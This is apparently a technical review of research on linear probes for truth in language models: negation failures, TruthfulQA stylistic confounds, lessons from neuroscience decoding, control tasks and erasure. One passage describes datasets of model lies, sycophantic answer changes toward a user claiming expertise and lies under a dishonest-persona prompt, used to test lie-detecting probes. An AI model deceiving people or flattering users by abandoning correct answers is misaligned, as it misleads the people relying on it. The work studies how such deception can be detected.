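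Levinstein and Herrmann then negated the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes' accuracy fell to 37–41% on the negated facts, and from 72–77% to 43–56% on the negated statements about companies. A probe that scored 82% on the facts and ignored the "not" entirely would score 18% on their negations, so these probes took some account of the negation, but not enough to classify the statements reliably.

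Levinstein and Herrmann added the affirmative versions of the facts they were testing to the training data, along with 550 labelled negations about companies, but accuracy on the negated facts rose only slightly, to 53–60%. They concluded that the original probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training sentences but stops doing so in even slightly different ones.

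Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation in 2024. They found that true and false statements separate along two directions. One, the general direction, works whatever the polarity. The other is polarity-dependent: it separates true from false affirmative statements but reverses for negated ones. In the notation above, an activation $a$ is roughly

$$a \approx \mu + t\,v_G + t\,p\,v_P$$

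where $\mu$ is an average activation, $v_G$ the general direction and $v_P$ the polarity-dependent one. True and false affirmative statements differ along $v_G + v_P$, and negated ones along $v_G - v_P$. A probe trained only on affirmative statements will learn something close to the sum. How well it then separates negated statements depends on

$$(v_G + v_P)\cdot(v_G - v_P) = \|v_G\|^2 - \|v_P\|^2$$

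The probe works on negations if the general component $v_G$ is larger than the polarity-dependent component $v_P$, performs at chance if the two are equal, and labels true negations false and false ones true if $v_G$ is smaller. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels $v_P$ and leaves $v_G$.

Bürger and colleagues found this structure in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B. A detector built on the general direction detected simple falsehoods with 95% accuracy and more complex, realistic lies with 82%. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) reports a replication in Llama-2 that used a different method and sentences about cities. It recovered three perpendicular directions, corresponding to $t$, $t \times p$ and $p$.

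The general direction might still be a combination of other features, such as one that reverses for French text. A reader raised this possibility under an online summary of *Truth is Universal*, and Bürger replied that they could not rule it out, though the direction had generalized to new topics, new types of statement and different final punctuation. Balancing statements for negation removes only the confusion with negation, so an effect of French would have to be tested separately.

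### Layers, counting and instructions

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) ran the most detailed test of these limits so far in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They wrote nine tasks that need increasing numbers of steps. The factual tasks all depend on knowing which country a city is in.

| Task | What checking it takes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F0 | One fact | Paris is in France |
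| F1 | One fact and a negation | Paris is not in Australia |
| F2 | Two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany |
| F3 | Counting over 2 cities | Exactly 2 of Paris and Marseille are in France |
| F4 | Counting over 5 cities | Exactly 2 of Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing and Dortmund are in Germany |
| F5 | Two counts over 6 cities | Exactly 2 of the six are in Germany and 1 is in Greece |
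| A1 | One arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 |

Poulis and colleagues trained a linear probe on the final token's residual stream at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and did the same for three other models with two to nine billion parameters. They report AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one has an AUROC of 0.

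Probes trained and tested on the same task were almost perfect for F0 to F3 from the early or middle layers. Probes for the arithmetic and longer counting tasks worked only in later layers.

The F0 probes were near-perfect on plain facts from layer 4, but the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0 on the negated statements of F1. Testing only on affirmative sentences would have made the layer 4 probe look like an excellent truth probe. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same sentences handled negation well.

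The relative strength of the two directions explains the change. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction $v_P$ accounted for about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and the general direction $v_G$ for about 0.1. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounted for about 0.33. By layer 16, $v_G$ accounted for more than $v_P$, whose share was falling. This shift fits the equation, which predicts reversed readings while $v_P$ dominates and correct ones once $v_G$ does. Poulis and colleagues infer that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed property of its representation of truth.

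Counting was a harder problem. The F0 probes transferred well to F1, F2 and F3 at layer 25, but not to F4 and F5. A probe trained on F3 reached only 0.57 on F4, while one trained on F4 reached 0.82. F3 is probably easy because the model can check two cities separately, as in F2, without counting. When Poulis and colleagues lengthened the list one city at a time, the probes' performance on the task they were trained on dropped as soon as the list reached three cities.

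They argue that the model can't simply be failing at F4, since an AUROC of 0.82 shows that the information is there. This only partly answers the worry, because 0.82 is well short of 1 and they did not check how often the model itself counts correctly. If it often miscounts, a probe that tracked the model's assessment should do badly against the answer key. They also acknowledge a confound, which is that longer lists make longer sentences.

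Probes trained on one-step sums did worse on two-step sums and worse still on three-step sums, but they averaged 0.96 on F0 to F2. This transfer is better evidence for a general signal than transfer to another geography test would be, because "37 + 15 = 52" shares no content with sentences about Paris. A signal for how expected the last word is might explain the transfer to F0, but it explains the transfer to F1 less well, since "Australia" is an unlikely ending for "Paris is not in".

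Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For F0 to F2, the truth direction they found with these instructions was almost perpendicular to the one they found without them. The instructions improved some transfers, such as the one from two-step sums to simple facts, which rose to 0.96, but transfer to counting still failed. Different wordings of the instruction produced closely aligned directions.

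Dropping the word "Answer" from the prompt brought the direction back close to the uninstructed one, while ending the prompt in a colon or a full stop made little difference. This is probably because the cue makes the model compute its answer at the token where the probe reads, so the probe may be detecting the coming "yes" or "no". An unrelated opening sentence ("Green table running bright") also moved the directions, though less. A head that stands out on bare statements may therefore not do so on question-answer pairs.

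### The case for a general direction

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, suspected that the models, not the probes, caused the failure on negations. They trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones across six topics and eight Llama models. The probes succeeded on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B.

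The trend is plausible, but Bao and colleagues count any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, even 0.51. They also probed Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong in the instruction-tuned version of that model. By the equation above, results at that layer should be close to chance, above it for some topics and below it for others. Probes at a later layer might have passed all six.

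The worst result in the range matters most for the truthful heads, because Li and colleagues studied them in LLaMA-7B, the predecessor of the model that failed on every topic. That failure is a reason not to assume that LLaMA-7B has a consistent truth direction. It doesn't settle anything about their heads, though, because TruthfulQA has many negative answers, so their probes trained on both polarities.

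Bao and colleagues also found that probes trained on single statements beat chance on statements joined by "and" or "or", and on questions from two standard tests, MMLU and TriviaQA. Llama-3.1-8B's answers to TriviaQA questions were correct 55% of the time, but 64% of the answers that a probe accepted were correct. Probes on a copy of the model with random weights scored between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so the signal comes from what the model learned.

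More varied training data seems to help a lot. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, found that probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy elsewhere, whereas probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred well. The position of the falsehood is also worth varying. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that transfer from single statements to short conversations was good when the conversation ended on the falsehood but poor when more talk followed it. Ending every prompt with the same request to check the conversation for lies largely fixed this. An unrelated request to count letters also helped somewhat, so part of the failure came from the prompts ending differently.

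In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile the two camps. They propose that a model contains some truth directions shared by all domains, some shared by a few and some specific to one. A probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of these, so even if it fails on other domains, a general direction may still exist.

One study tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on five kinds of statement: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe trained on any one kind transferred well to the others. The study then added two kinds of lie. In the sycophantic set, the model changes its answer to a science question after a user who claims expertise states a different one. In the "expectation-inverted" set, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and a true statement counts as the lie because it breaks that instruction.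 Probes trained on the original five kinds of statement scored about 0.55 on these sets, barely above chance, but a probe trained on all the data did well on every set.

This broad transfer counts against the idea that the probes detect literal truth. The fictional set labels "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true. The ethical set labels "I told the jury the correct information" as positive because the conduct is right, although nobody could say whether the sentence is true. A property shared by statements about geometry, fiction and honest testimony looks more like general acceptability. Unlike a detector of literal truth, the probe trained on everything must also reverse its output under the dishonest prompt to do well on the expectation-inverted set.

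The sycophantic set is also hard to interpret, because a model that defers to someone with a doctorate in mathematics may have changed its assessment. Its new answer would then not be a lie, and a probe should not flag it.

Part of the disagreement has been about geometry. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found nearly perpendicular truth directions for different tasks, which suggests unrelated signals. Ying and colleagues object that activations vary along fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions in their model, so two probes can point in very different directions and still classify alike. They compare probes $w_A$ and $w_B$ with a measure that weights each direction by how much the test data vary along it:

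$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations. The measure predicts transfer almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.98$, against 0.56 for the ordinary angle). This is partly expected, because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements, and probes whose scores agree will usually classify alike. Still, the result shows that a right angle between two directions is weak evidence of two separate signals.

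To show that narrow directions also exist, Ying and colleagues removed the directions shared across domains from the activations and trained new probes on what remained. The new probes still worked in their own domain but performed near chance in the others. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction could be a sum of such narrow ones, which would explain why steering along it slightly worsened the model's answers.

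### From layers to heads

The negation results of Levinstein and Herrmann, Bürger and colleagues, Poulis and colleagues, and Bao and colleagues all come from whole layers, as do the transfer results of Ying and colleagues. The 83.3% for LLaMA-7B comes from a single head, head 18 in layer 14. Results for a layer do not carry over to the heads in it, so each truthful head needs its own negation test. One head at layer 7 might write a polarity-independent signal that the rest of the residual stream masks, and the residual stream at layer 16 might hold a good general direction to which no single head contributes much.

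### Word cues in TruthfulQA

Li and colleagues ranked their heads on TruthfulQA, which was not balanced in this way. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (Turner and Kurzeja, January 2025) showed that its multiple-choice version is easy to beat without reading the questions. Only one option is right, so two options that mean the same thing must both be wrong. For example, this rules out the options that "Puff the Magic Dragon" is about smoking weed and that it is about smoking marijuana. Choosing the odd one out also works well. Together, the two tricks could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy, against 22.4% for guessing, and a rough implementation got about two thirds of the questions right.

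These tricks do not apply directly to the heads, because the tricks rely on comparing the options, while Li and colleagues' probes read one question-answer pair at a time. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, by the benchmark's makers, explains that many reference answers were written as paraphrases of others to help grade free-form responses. It replaces the old format with a choice between one true and one false answer.

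The correct answer in the new format can also often be guessed without the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to choose between the two answers without the question, and it got 83% right. The closeness to 83.3% is a coincidence. The result doesn't measure wording alone, because the model can also use knowledge from its training. For example, "You will have seven years of bad luck" is recognizable as superstition without the question.

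A much cruder classifier gives a cleaner measure. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, described each answer by six numbers that carry no information about its subject:

- whether it opens with a negation
- how many negations it contains
- how much it hedges
- how many words it has
- how long its words are on average
- how varied its vocabulary is

A logistic regression using only these features classified 68.9% of 1,580 answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The count of negations contributed the most, and accuracy fell to 62.5% without it. According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

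This confound differs from the one in the city sentences, where a misleading detector followed the product $t \times p$. In TruthfulQA, a detector of $p$ alone does fairly well, although it would do no better than chance on a balanced set. An attention head could supply that signal by picking up a "no" or "not" earlier in the answer.

The 83.3% is therefore much weaker evidence about truth than it seems, but subtracting 68.9 from it would not isolate the contribution of truth, because the two tasks differ. Li and colleagues' probe read activations that reflected the question as well as the answer, and on their larger collection, always choosing "false" scores about 56%. Six crude features also set only a lower limit on how much the wording reveals. However, Namjoo and colleagues point out that "no" is often the right reply to a question about a misconception, so a head that did track truth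 would also correlate with negation.

They also provide data for a better test. They removed the pairs that most reinforced the cues, which left 476 questions on which the six features barely beat chance. They also wrote 131 new questions with the cues reversed, so that the false answer contains the "no" and the hedging and is longer. A classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B and trained on the full TruthfulQA got 26.7% of these right, far below chance, so it had learned the wording. Training on the cleaned subset raised this to 45.0%. If the probe on head 18 also fell below 50% on the reversed questions, its 83.3% accuracy would depend heavily on style. If it stayed near 80%, this objection would be much weaker.

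### A truthful persona

Style might also be part of what the model represents. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2024) try to explain why truth should be decodable from a model whose training text isn't labelled true or false. They propose that truthful writers resemble one another, and so do untruthful ones. Inferring which group, or persona, a writer belongs to would help the model predict text, and it could then expect a truthful writer to be right even on subjects it has never seen that writer discuss. On this view, a probe labelled "truth" detects a truthful persona.

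They offer two main pieces of evidence. First, a probe can predict whether a model's answer will be truthful before the model writes it, so the probe can't be detecting the truth of the answer itself. Second, fine-tuning a model to give true answers on some topics makes it more truthful on others. Both findings fit the hypothesis, but the probe might only be detecting questions that the model tends to get wrong, and fine-tuning might teach general caution. In an experiment with artificial arithmetic data, they also found that whether a model could infer a truthful persona depended on the structure of its training data.

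The persona hypothesis would explain the TruthfulQA cues. Phrases like "There is no scientific evidence that..." suggest a careful writer, so a head that detected careful writers would separate many true answers from false ones even if it did not encode whether the claims were true.

A researcher can separate truth from the speaker's reliability by attributing both true and false statements to both reliable and unreliable speakers, as with polarity. A head that tracks only the speaker should give equally low readings to true and false sentences from the same known liar, while a head that tracks the claim should give them different readings. The dishonest-person prompt in Ying and colleagues' study comes close to this test. A true statement counts as the lie there, so a probe that followed literal truth would score near 0, one that followed obedience to the prompt would score near 1, and one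 that registered only the speaker would score 0.5. The ordinary truth probes scored about 0.55.

That result fits the persona hypothesis, but it could also occur if the probe had stopped working under an unfamiliar prompt. The reverse transfer fits the hypothesis less well. A probe trained on inverted labels under the dishonest prompt scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it had partly learned to label true statements as false. It could have learned this only if the activations still differed between true and false statements when the same dishonest speaker made all of them.

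## What a successful probe shows

Suppose a probe on some head stays accurate on negations, odd wordings and unfamiliar topics. Probes on whole layers sometimes come close, and Bao and colleagues found that theirs even worked on summaries when the prompt supplied the source text. Concluding from such a result that the model represents truth requires a kind of inference that neuroscientists who train classifiers on brain scans have debated at length.

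### The decoder's dictum

The decoder's dictum holds that if someone can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, this is strong evidence about what the pattern represents. Ritchie and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning behind it roughly as follows:

1. If a classifier can tell two conditions apart from the activity in a brain area, the activity contains information about the difference.
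2. If the area represents the difference in a code that the rest of the brain uses, there must be some way to decode it.
3. A state represents what it carries information about, provided the information is in a format the brain can use.
4. A linear classifier weights its inputs and adds them up, roughly as neurons do, so whatever it can read, the brain could read too.

The argument depends mostly on comparing classifiers with neurons. Neuroscientists already reject the dictum for nonlinear classifiers because these are powerful enough to extract almost anything. Ritchie and colleagues argue that linear classifiers are also "greedy": they use any difference between the conditions, whether or not the brain uses it.

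Their clearest example is the primary visual cortex, or V1. Its neurons respond to edges at particular orientations, and classifiers can decode the orientation of a striped pattern from functional MRI scans of the area. Researchers don't know why this works. The scanner measures blood flow in blocks of tissue more than 2 mm across, and the clusters of neurons that prefer one orientation are no larger than that, so each block should respond about equally to all orientations. Each block may happen to contain slightly more neurons that prefer one orientation, V1 as a whole may respond more strongly to lines that radiate from the centre of gaze, or the classifier may be picking up the edges of the striped patch. The dictum is correct here, since V1 does represent orientation, but the classifier may have succeeded because of an incidental feature of V1's anatomy.

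Decoding accuracy can be a misleading guide to which brain areas code motion. Most neurons in area MT+ code the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to motion at all. Yet in one study, researchers decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from MT+. The difference appears to come from a response bias that exists in V1 and its neighbours but not in MT+. Ranking visual areas by decoding accuracy, as Li and colleagues ranked attention heads, would therefore wrongly place V1 above MT+.

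The fusiform face area responds strongly to faces, and many researchers had interpreted it as a specialized module. In 2001, Haxby and colleagues left it out of their analysis and could still decode faces from the surrounding cortex. Decoding therefore can't support the claim that only the fusiform area represents faces. If being able to decode something from a region shows that the region represents it, then the surrounding cortex represents faces too. Otherwise, decoding can't show that even the fusiform area represents them.

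Some of these problems come from the scanner and don't arise in a language model, where a researcher can record every activation exactly. But a probe, like a classifier trained on scanner data, uses any information that improves its accuracy. A probe trained on TruthfulQA will use the word "no" if that helps, regardless of how the model uses it.

### Better decoding and links to behaviour

Ritchie and colleagues consider three replies, one of which is that no working scientist believes the dictum. They answer by listing studies and reviews that rely on it and quoting a paper that defines decoding as "the reading out of representational content from measured activity".

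Another reply is to trust only the areas where decoding works best, but the motion results count against this. It would also imply that poor decoding is evidence that an area does not represent something, which is wrong too. In macaques, fMRI classifiers failed to decode face identity from areas where single-neuron recordings show that it is strongly represented. Similarly, a head on which a linear probe performs at chance may still carry the information in a form the probe can't detect.

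The most serious reply is that decoding is good enough when it predicts behaviour. In one experiment, people in a scanner judged the shapes of objects. Shape could be decoded from both early visual areas and the lateral occipital cortex, but only decoding from the lateral occipital cortex worked on trials that people got right and failed on trials they got wrong. This suggests that only the lateral occipital signal guided their answers.

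Ritchie and colleagues consider this valuable but insufficient evidence. Activity in V1 can predict whether someone is experiencing a visual illusion, although V1 mainly encodes simple features such as orientation and brightness. They attribute this to the effect of early processing on the later processing that produces the behaviour. More generally, a brain area can carry a signal that the brain doesn't use but that reliably accompanies one it does.

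Ritchie and colleagues suggest a stricter test than accuracy, in which a psychological model links the layout of the activations to details of behaviour. For example, the further a brain pattern lies from a classifier's boundary between two categories, the faster people categorize the object. The equivalent for a truth probe would be that the language model answers most confidently about statements far from the probe's boundary. This test seems open to the same objection as accuracy, since a signal that only accompanies the one the model uses could show the same pattern. Ritchie and colleagues say that such results are suggestive but don't settle what a brain area represents.

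### How much of the work the probe does

A greedy classifier might also succeed by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They studied probes that read a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Their control task keeps the same words and the same 45 tags but gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it keeps wherever it appears. "Dog" might always count as a preposition. Since no model has any reason to learn these tags, they reasoned, a probe can get them right only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. They then define

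$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. A small neural network was about as accurate on the real tags, at 97.3%, but it also scored 92.8% on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0).

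*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the control task looks nothing like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one tag in the control task, so the best possible probe for that task simply memorizes each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that scored 74.48% on random tags, even though other experiments suggested it was the least likely to learn the task by itself. The paper questions the assumption that a high control score must come from the probe rather than the activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels and the probe together, which directly penalizes complicated probes.

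Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends them and says high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes" the property. That claim is too strong, because a probe that detected only negation in TruthfulQA would score much higher on the real labels than on random ones, and so would count as selective.

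Memorization is a minor concern for probes on the truthful heads. A linear probe can fit random labels on roughly twice as many examples as it has weights, or about 250 examples for a probe with 128 weights. Li and colleagues trained each of their 128-weight probes on more than 4,700. A probe on the full residual stream of LLaMA-7B, with 4,096 weights and a few hundred statements, could fit any labels, so only its accuracy on new statements is informative.

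A control is more useful when it targets a known confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Patching worked more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the success labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

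The same control would work for TruthfulQA. A researcher would group the answers by how many negations they contain and shuffle the true and false labels within each group. A probe trained on the shuffled labels could still learn that answers with more negations are more often true, but nothing about the truth of individual answers. If this probe scored nearly as well as the real probe on head 18, negation would explain most of the 83.3%.

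Statements with no right answer provide another check. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) tested probes on 16 models with statements about invented things the models can't have learned about, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Even when allowed to abstain, common true/false probes often confidently labelled such statements true or false. Their scores therefore can't measure how much support the model has for a claim. This may be a flaw in the probes, since probes trained on three classes (true, false and neither) did much better.

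### What could read the signal

A control task compares one probe with another, so it doesn't show whether any part of the model reads the information that the probe reads. In *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016) argue that this is the central question about any decoded signal. They start from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, in which a message needs a receiver that can decode it.

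Their example is a thermostat whose wire carries current to a heater. If the heater runs whenever current flows, a steady current means "stay on". But if each pulse of current switches the heater from on to off or back, the effect of a pulse depends on whether the heater is already running. Measuring the wire alone therefore can't show what the current means.

de-Wit and colleagues complain that neuroscientists usually treat the experimenter as the receiver, when they should ask what the rest of the cortex can decode. A classifier may combine signals from the whole of V1, while each part of V2, the next visual area, gets input from only a small patch of V1. It is therefore doubtful that anything in V2 could do what the classifier does. They also describe a brain-damaged patient known as DF, whose V1 still contains an orderly map of the visual field. An observer could use the map to work out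 where objects are, but DF is severely impaired at judging their positions relative to one another.

The dictum's comparison between a linear classifier and the system's own way of reading is better founded for transformers than for brains. In a transformer, every later component at the same token position reads the whole residual stream, and later heads can also read it from subsequent positions. After a normalization step, each of these components starts by applying a linear map to what it reads.

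Each component is still more sensitive to some directions than to others, and the weights show which. Let $\theta$ be the difference between a head's average activations for true and false statements. (The probe's own weights are less suitable, because they are a recipe for detecting the difference and not the difference itself.) Moving the activation of head $h$ in layer $l$ by $\theta$ changes the residual stream by $Q_l^h\theta$. Leaving normalization aside, it changes the input of head $h'$ in a later layer $l'$ by

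$$P_{l'}^{h'} Q_l^h \theta$$

If this vector is close to zero, the later head receives almost none of the signal directly, though a component in between might relay it. The calculation for an MLP or the final output layer is the same, with that component's input matrix in place of $P$. The result is rarely exactly zero, so we have to compare its size with the results for random directions in the same head. A large value shows that a component may receive the signal, but not that it uses it.

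For some purposes, it only matters whether the experimenter can read the signal. de-Wit and colleagues mention lie detection and checking whether a coma patient is conscious. Likewise, an engineer who wants to flag false answers can use a reliable probe even if no part of the model uses the same signal. But the probe's reliability doesn't show that the model represents truth.

### Removing the property

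A more direct way to find out whether a model relies on a property is to erase it from the activations and see what happens. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, an early transformer that predicts words from the text on both sides of them. They trained a linear probe with weights $w$ and removed its direction from every activation $h$:

$$h' = h - \frac{w^\top h}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

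Then they trained a new probe on the result, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than guessing. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

A probe identified with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, and with 83% accuracy whether it ended one. Erasing this information from BERT's last layer did not reduce the accuracy of its word predictions, which stayed at about 94%. Erasing coarse part of speech (noun, verb and so on) cut accuracy to 61.9%, compared with 89.7% when random directions were erased. In these tests, BERT's input included the word it was predicting. When that word was hidden, erasing the phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

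Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage from erasure. Six properties are too few to rule out a correlation, but the phrase-boundary result alone shows that a model can contain information that is easy to decode but that it hardly uses at that point. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used the information in an earlier layer. They also warn that their method removes only what a linear probe can find and whatever correlates with it.

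The method removed a great deal else. Erasing grammatical dependencies required removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments and compared the original method with mean projection, which removes only one direction per class, based on the class averages. BERT's accuracy before any removal was 94.1%.

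| Property erased | Original method | Random control | Mean projection | Random control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Grammatical dependency | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |

With the original method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so those results are not evidence that BERT uses those two. Mean projection produced smaller drops, but they were clearly larger than the control's. LEACE, which removes all linearly decodable information with as little distortion as possible, gave similar results. BERT seems to use all three properties, though less than the first experiments suggested.

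Truth should be easier to erase than grammar. Because it has only two labels, mean projection removes just one direction out of a head's 128, the direction along which Li and colleagues steered. But the result may be harder to interpret. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for methods of explaining model behaviour, applies LEACE only to concepts that can be absent, such as a symptom of a disease. It treats erasure as ill-defined for a concept like gender, which changes from one value to another. Truth looks similar to gender, since erasing it leaves activations between "true" and "false" that the model may never normally produce. Statements about places like Staakess could serve as a reference point. If the erased activations resembled the activations for those statements, erasure would be closer to removing the model's classification of a statement as true or false than to scrambling it.

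### How a truth signal can arise

Li and colleagues read each head at the last token of a finished answer. Information in these models flows only forward, so a signal at that token can affect what the model writes next but not the answer itself. It is unclear why a model would assess a statement that is already complete.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) uses a very small model to suggest a reason. It proposes that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model that detects a false statement can predict that more will follow. This is a version of Joshi and colleagues' persona hypothesis that doesn't assume truthful and untruthful writers use different words.

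Their training texts have four tokens: a subject $x$, its attribute $y$, a second subject $x'$ and its attribute $y'$. An example would be "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that works out from the first pair which kind of text it is reading can predict $y'$ better. When there are very many possible attributes, knowing this reduces its average loss by

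$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits. That is a full bit if half the texts are true, but only 0.08 bits if 99% are.

The simplest version of the model has one layer and one attention head, which attends equally to all the tokens so far. Write $g(x)$ for the correct attribute of $x$, $e_z$ for the input vector of token $z$, and $u_z$ for the direction that raises the score of $z$ as the next token. After training, the head's combined contribution from the first pair is

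$$\zeta(x,y) = -\alpha_1 e_x + \alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)} + \beta_1 u_{g(x)} - \beta_2 u_y$$

where all four coefficients are positive. The subject adds the attribute that ought to follow it, and the attribute that did follow subtracts itself. The two $e$ terms do the same for the subject. If the pair is true, $g(x)$ is $y$ and the terms partly cancel. If it is false, they all remain. The squared length of $\zeta$ is therefore smaller for a true pair, by $2\alpha_1\alpha_2 + 2\beta_1\beta_2$.

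Normalization then divides the whole vector by its length. The vector is shorter after a true pair, so the division magnifies everything else in it, including the prediction for the second subject. This makes the model more confident in the facts it has memorized. Normalization also makes true and false pairs linearly separable. The receiver in this model is therefore known. Normalization converts the mismatch into a level of confidence, which the output layer uses.

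Ravfogel and colleagues also trained a version in which the attention and the input vectors could change. With 99% true texts, it memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches, but true and false became separable only after about 7,500. When every text was true, no separation appeared. Probe performance depended strongly on the position tested. In models with 256-dimensional activations, probes reached an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91 at the second subject, where the signal is needed, but only 0.57 to 0.60 at the end of the first pair. Models with three layers usually computed the signal at the end of the first pair and then copied it to the second subject. A search for truthful heads in such a model could select the head that only copies the signal.

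The evidence from larger models and natural text is more limited. In statements about which language someone speaks, Llama-3-8B gave the correct language about 4.5 times as much probability after two true sentences as after two false ones. Adding a truth direction at layer 11 tended to raise the probability after false sentences. Ravfogel and colleagues also found that, in 2,913 news articles, two "certain-false" events appeared in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. But labels of this kind record whether a text presents an event as having happened, so a "certain-false" event is typically one that the article says did not happen. The finding may therefore show that denials appear together, rather than false statements.

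The way this signal arises supports calling it "truth" in one respect. The training texts contain no stylistic cues, so a linear signal can arise from comparing a claim with what the model has memorized. Such a signal is close to the model's assessment of the claim, and the model uses it.

In other respects, the word "truth" fits this mechanism less well. Ravfogel and colleagues define the true attribute as the one that appears most often with a subject in training, and conclude that the encoding can arise "without any built-in semantics". If most of the training texts gave Sydney as the capital of Australia, the same mechanism would mark "Canberra" as the error. It would presumably also react to a misquoted nursery rhyme, because it compares an expected word with the actual one and cannot distinguish facts from familiar phrases. Such a signal would be wrong on negated sentences, so the larger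 models whose probes handle negation must compute something more.

The toy texts also don't separate the truth of a statement from the reliability of its source, because each source is either right both times or guessing both times. Separating them would require longer texts in which a reliable source occasionally makes a mistake.

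## Selecting heads without creating the pattern one is looking for

Li and colleagues ranked LLaMA-7B's 1,024 heads by probe accuracy and kept the best 48. The same procedure would have produced 48 heads if all 1,024 had carried the same information, or none at all, so a list of truthful heads isn't evidence that truth has a particular place in the model. Evidence for that would be a clear gap in probe accuracy between the selected heads and the rest that remains on data not used to choose them.

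### What luck can do with 1,024 heads

Li and colleagues validated their probes on about 1,184 answers, a fifth of the 5,918. For a probe that guesses, each answer is a coin toss, so the standard error of its accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1184}} \approx 0.0145$$

or about 1.5 percentage points. A single guessing probe will usually score between 47% and 53%, but the best of many will do better. The largest of 1,024 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 3.25 standard errors above the mean, so the best of 1,024 uninformative heads would score about 55%. If the right baseline is 56%, which a probe can reach by always answering "false", the best would score 61% at most.

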